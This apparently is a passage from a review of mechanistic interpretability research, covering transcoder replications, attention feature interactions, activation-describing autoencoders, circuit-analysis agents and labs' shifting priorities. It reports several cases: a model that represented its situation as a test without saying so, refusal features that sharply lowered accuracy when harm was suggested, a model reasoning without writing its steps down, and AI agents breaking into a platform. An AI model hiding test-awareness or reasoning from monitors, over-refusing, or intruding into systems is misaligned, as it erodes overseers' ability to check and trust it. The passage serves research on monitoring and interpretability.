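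The greater-than task is a good test because Hanna and colleagues had already found that MLPs do the comparison. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder has 589,824 features, 16 for every MLP neuron in the model. Goodfire built the graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected the features with the largest effects on the top ten logits, and measured which years each feature promoted for about 100 different start years.

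The graph recovered the broad route from the end of the start year to the last position. It also contained features that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Some of these features respond to larger numbers in general, including prices and percentages. The graph also had features for odd and even numbers, which Goodfire had not expected.

The transcoder features matched the known neurons less closely in their details. Hanna and colleagues' neurons together move the cutoff as the start year changes. One of the most influential transcoder features promotes years above about 60 whatever the start year, so it can support 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14. Goodfire chose the features using a start year of 11, which makes a feature like this likely to appear, and a graph for a different year might well contain others. The replication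 therefore recovered what the MLPs do, but did not clearly show how they adjust the cutoff.

Learned features are not always better units than the model's own coordinates. In a second part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tried to locate variables such as the position of the correct answer in a list of four. They swapped the selected components between prompts and checked whether the model's output changed as the hypothesis predicted. In Gemma-2-2B, it did so for 48% of swaps with sparse autoencoder features, 56% with ordinary coordinates of the residual stream, and 79% with directions trained specifically for that variable, averaged over layers and sets of prompts. The most successful method needed a researcher to name the variable first. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, so the result may not apply to transcoders.

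Features can also help explain an attention pattern. If the residual stream at position *i* is approximately a sum of feature directions, $x_i \approx \sum_p u_{ip} v_p$, then the attention score splits into pairs:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{p,\,q} u_{ip}\,u_{jq}\,(v_p W_Q)(v_q W_K)^\top$$

Each term shows how much a feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together raise or lower the attention between the two positions. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used such feature interactions to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when the prompt suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Interactions between refusal features at the current position and harm features at the correct option reduced attention to that option.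 Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Goel and colleagues present this work as preliminary, but the intervention is good evidence that the feature contributes to the drop in accuracy.

Newer tools describe activations in text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction even if the description is false, so the team checked these findings with other methods. Like a probe, such a description doesn't show that the model uses the information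 described.

### Agents that analyse circuits

AI agents could take over the reading and interpretation as well. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. The agent didn't have to find the circuits, only to work out what each component does. It could patch activations, inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens and write its own test prompts. It proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and chose experiments to distinguish between them, using about 14 tool calls per component.

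GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. They often did, but the agent did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in a single response.

The published descriptions were an unreliable answer key. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

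A more serious problem is that the agent may already know the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. This wasn't obvious during the analysis, because Claude never said that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For a circuit it didn't openly recall, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone.

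Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results with randomly shuffled copies. Performance hardly changed at moderate noise levels but dropped sharply once the shuffled part made up more than 70% of the mix, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Below that level, the agent may have remembered the answer or may still have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

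They also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads that an agent puts in the same group should be more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings −0.28. The check tests only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

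Claude Opus 4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, so its scores are little evidence of what agents can do now. The memorization problem probably remains, because the same papers are more likely to be in newer models' training data. Unpublished tasks and models with deliberately built-in circuits would make fairer tests.

### How laboratories now judge the approach

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, although Lindsey doesn't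 consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The change also reflects a more urgent need. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Investigators also want to find out quickly what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

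Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues described shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. They added that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

The three-stage method would be hard to apply to a long run by an AI agent, because the run has no template that lines up positions for averaging and often no pair of tokens whose logits capture the decision. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model. Henry argues that nobody read the model's internals, which doesn't mean they were unreadable.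 That is fair, but it isn't evidence that circuit analysis would have helped.

Other researchers still think that studying a model's own parts is the right approach. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) rate the field's scalability as medium to low but call circuit discovery its most promising branch. Cammarata is far more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, he argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they mistook related meanings for arbitrary mixtures. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training.

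In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The essay acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. The estimate also conflicts with the findings of Gurnee and colleagues, who saw many early-layer neurons respond to unrelated phrases, though in smaller and older models.

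If the estimate holds, the third stage would be much easier, since researchers could interpret many neurons directly instead of training probes or transcoders. They would still have to find which of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons a given answer depends on, and a description of what activates a neuron doesn't show whether the answer depends on it.
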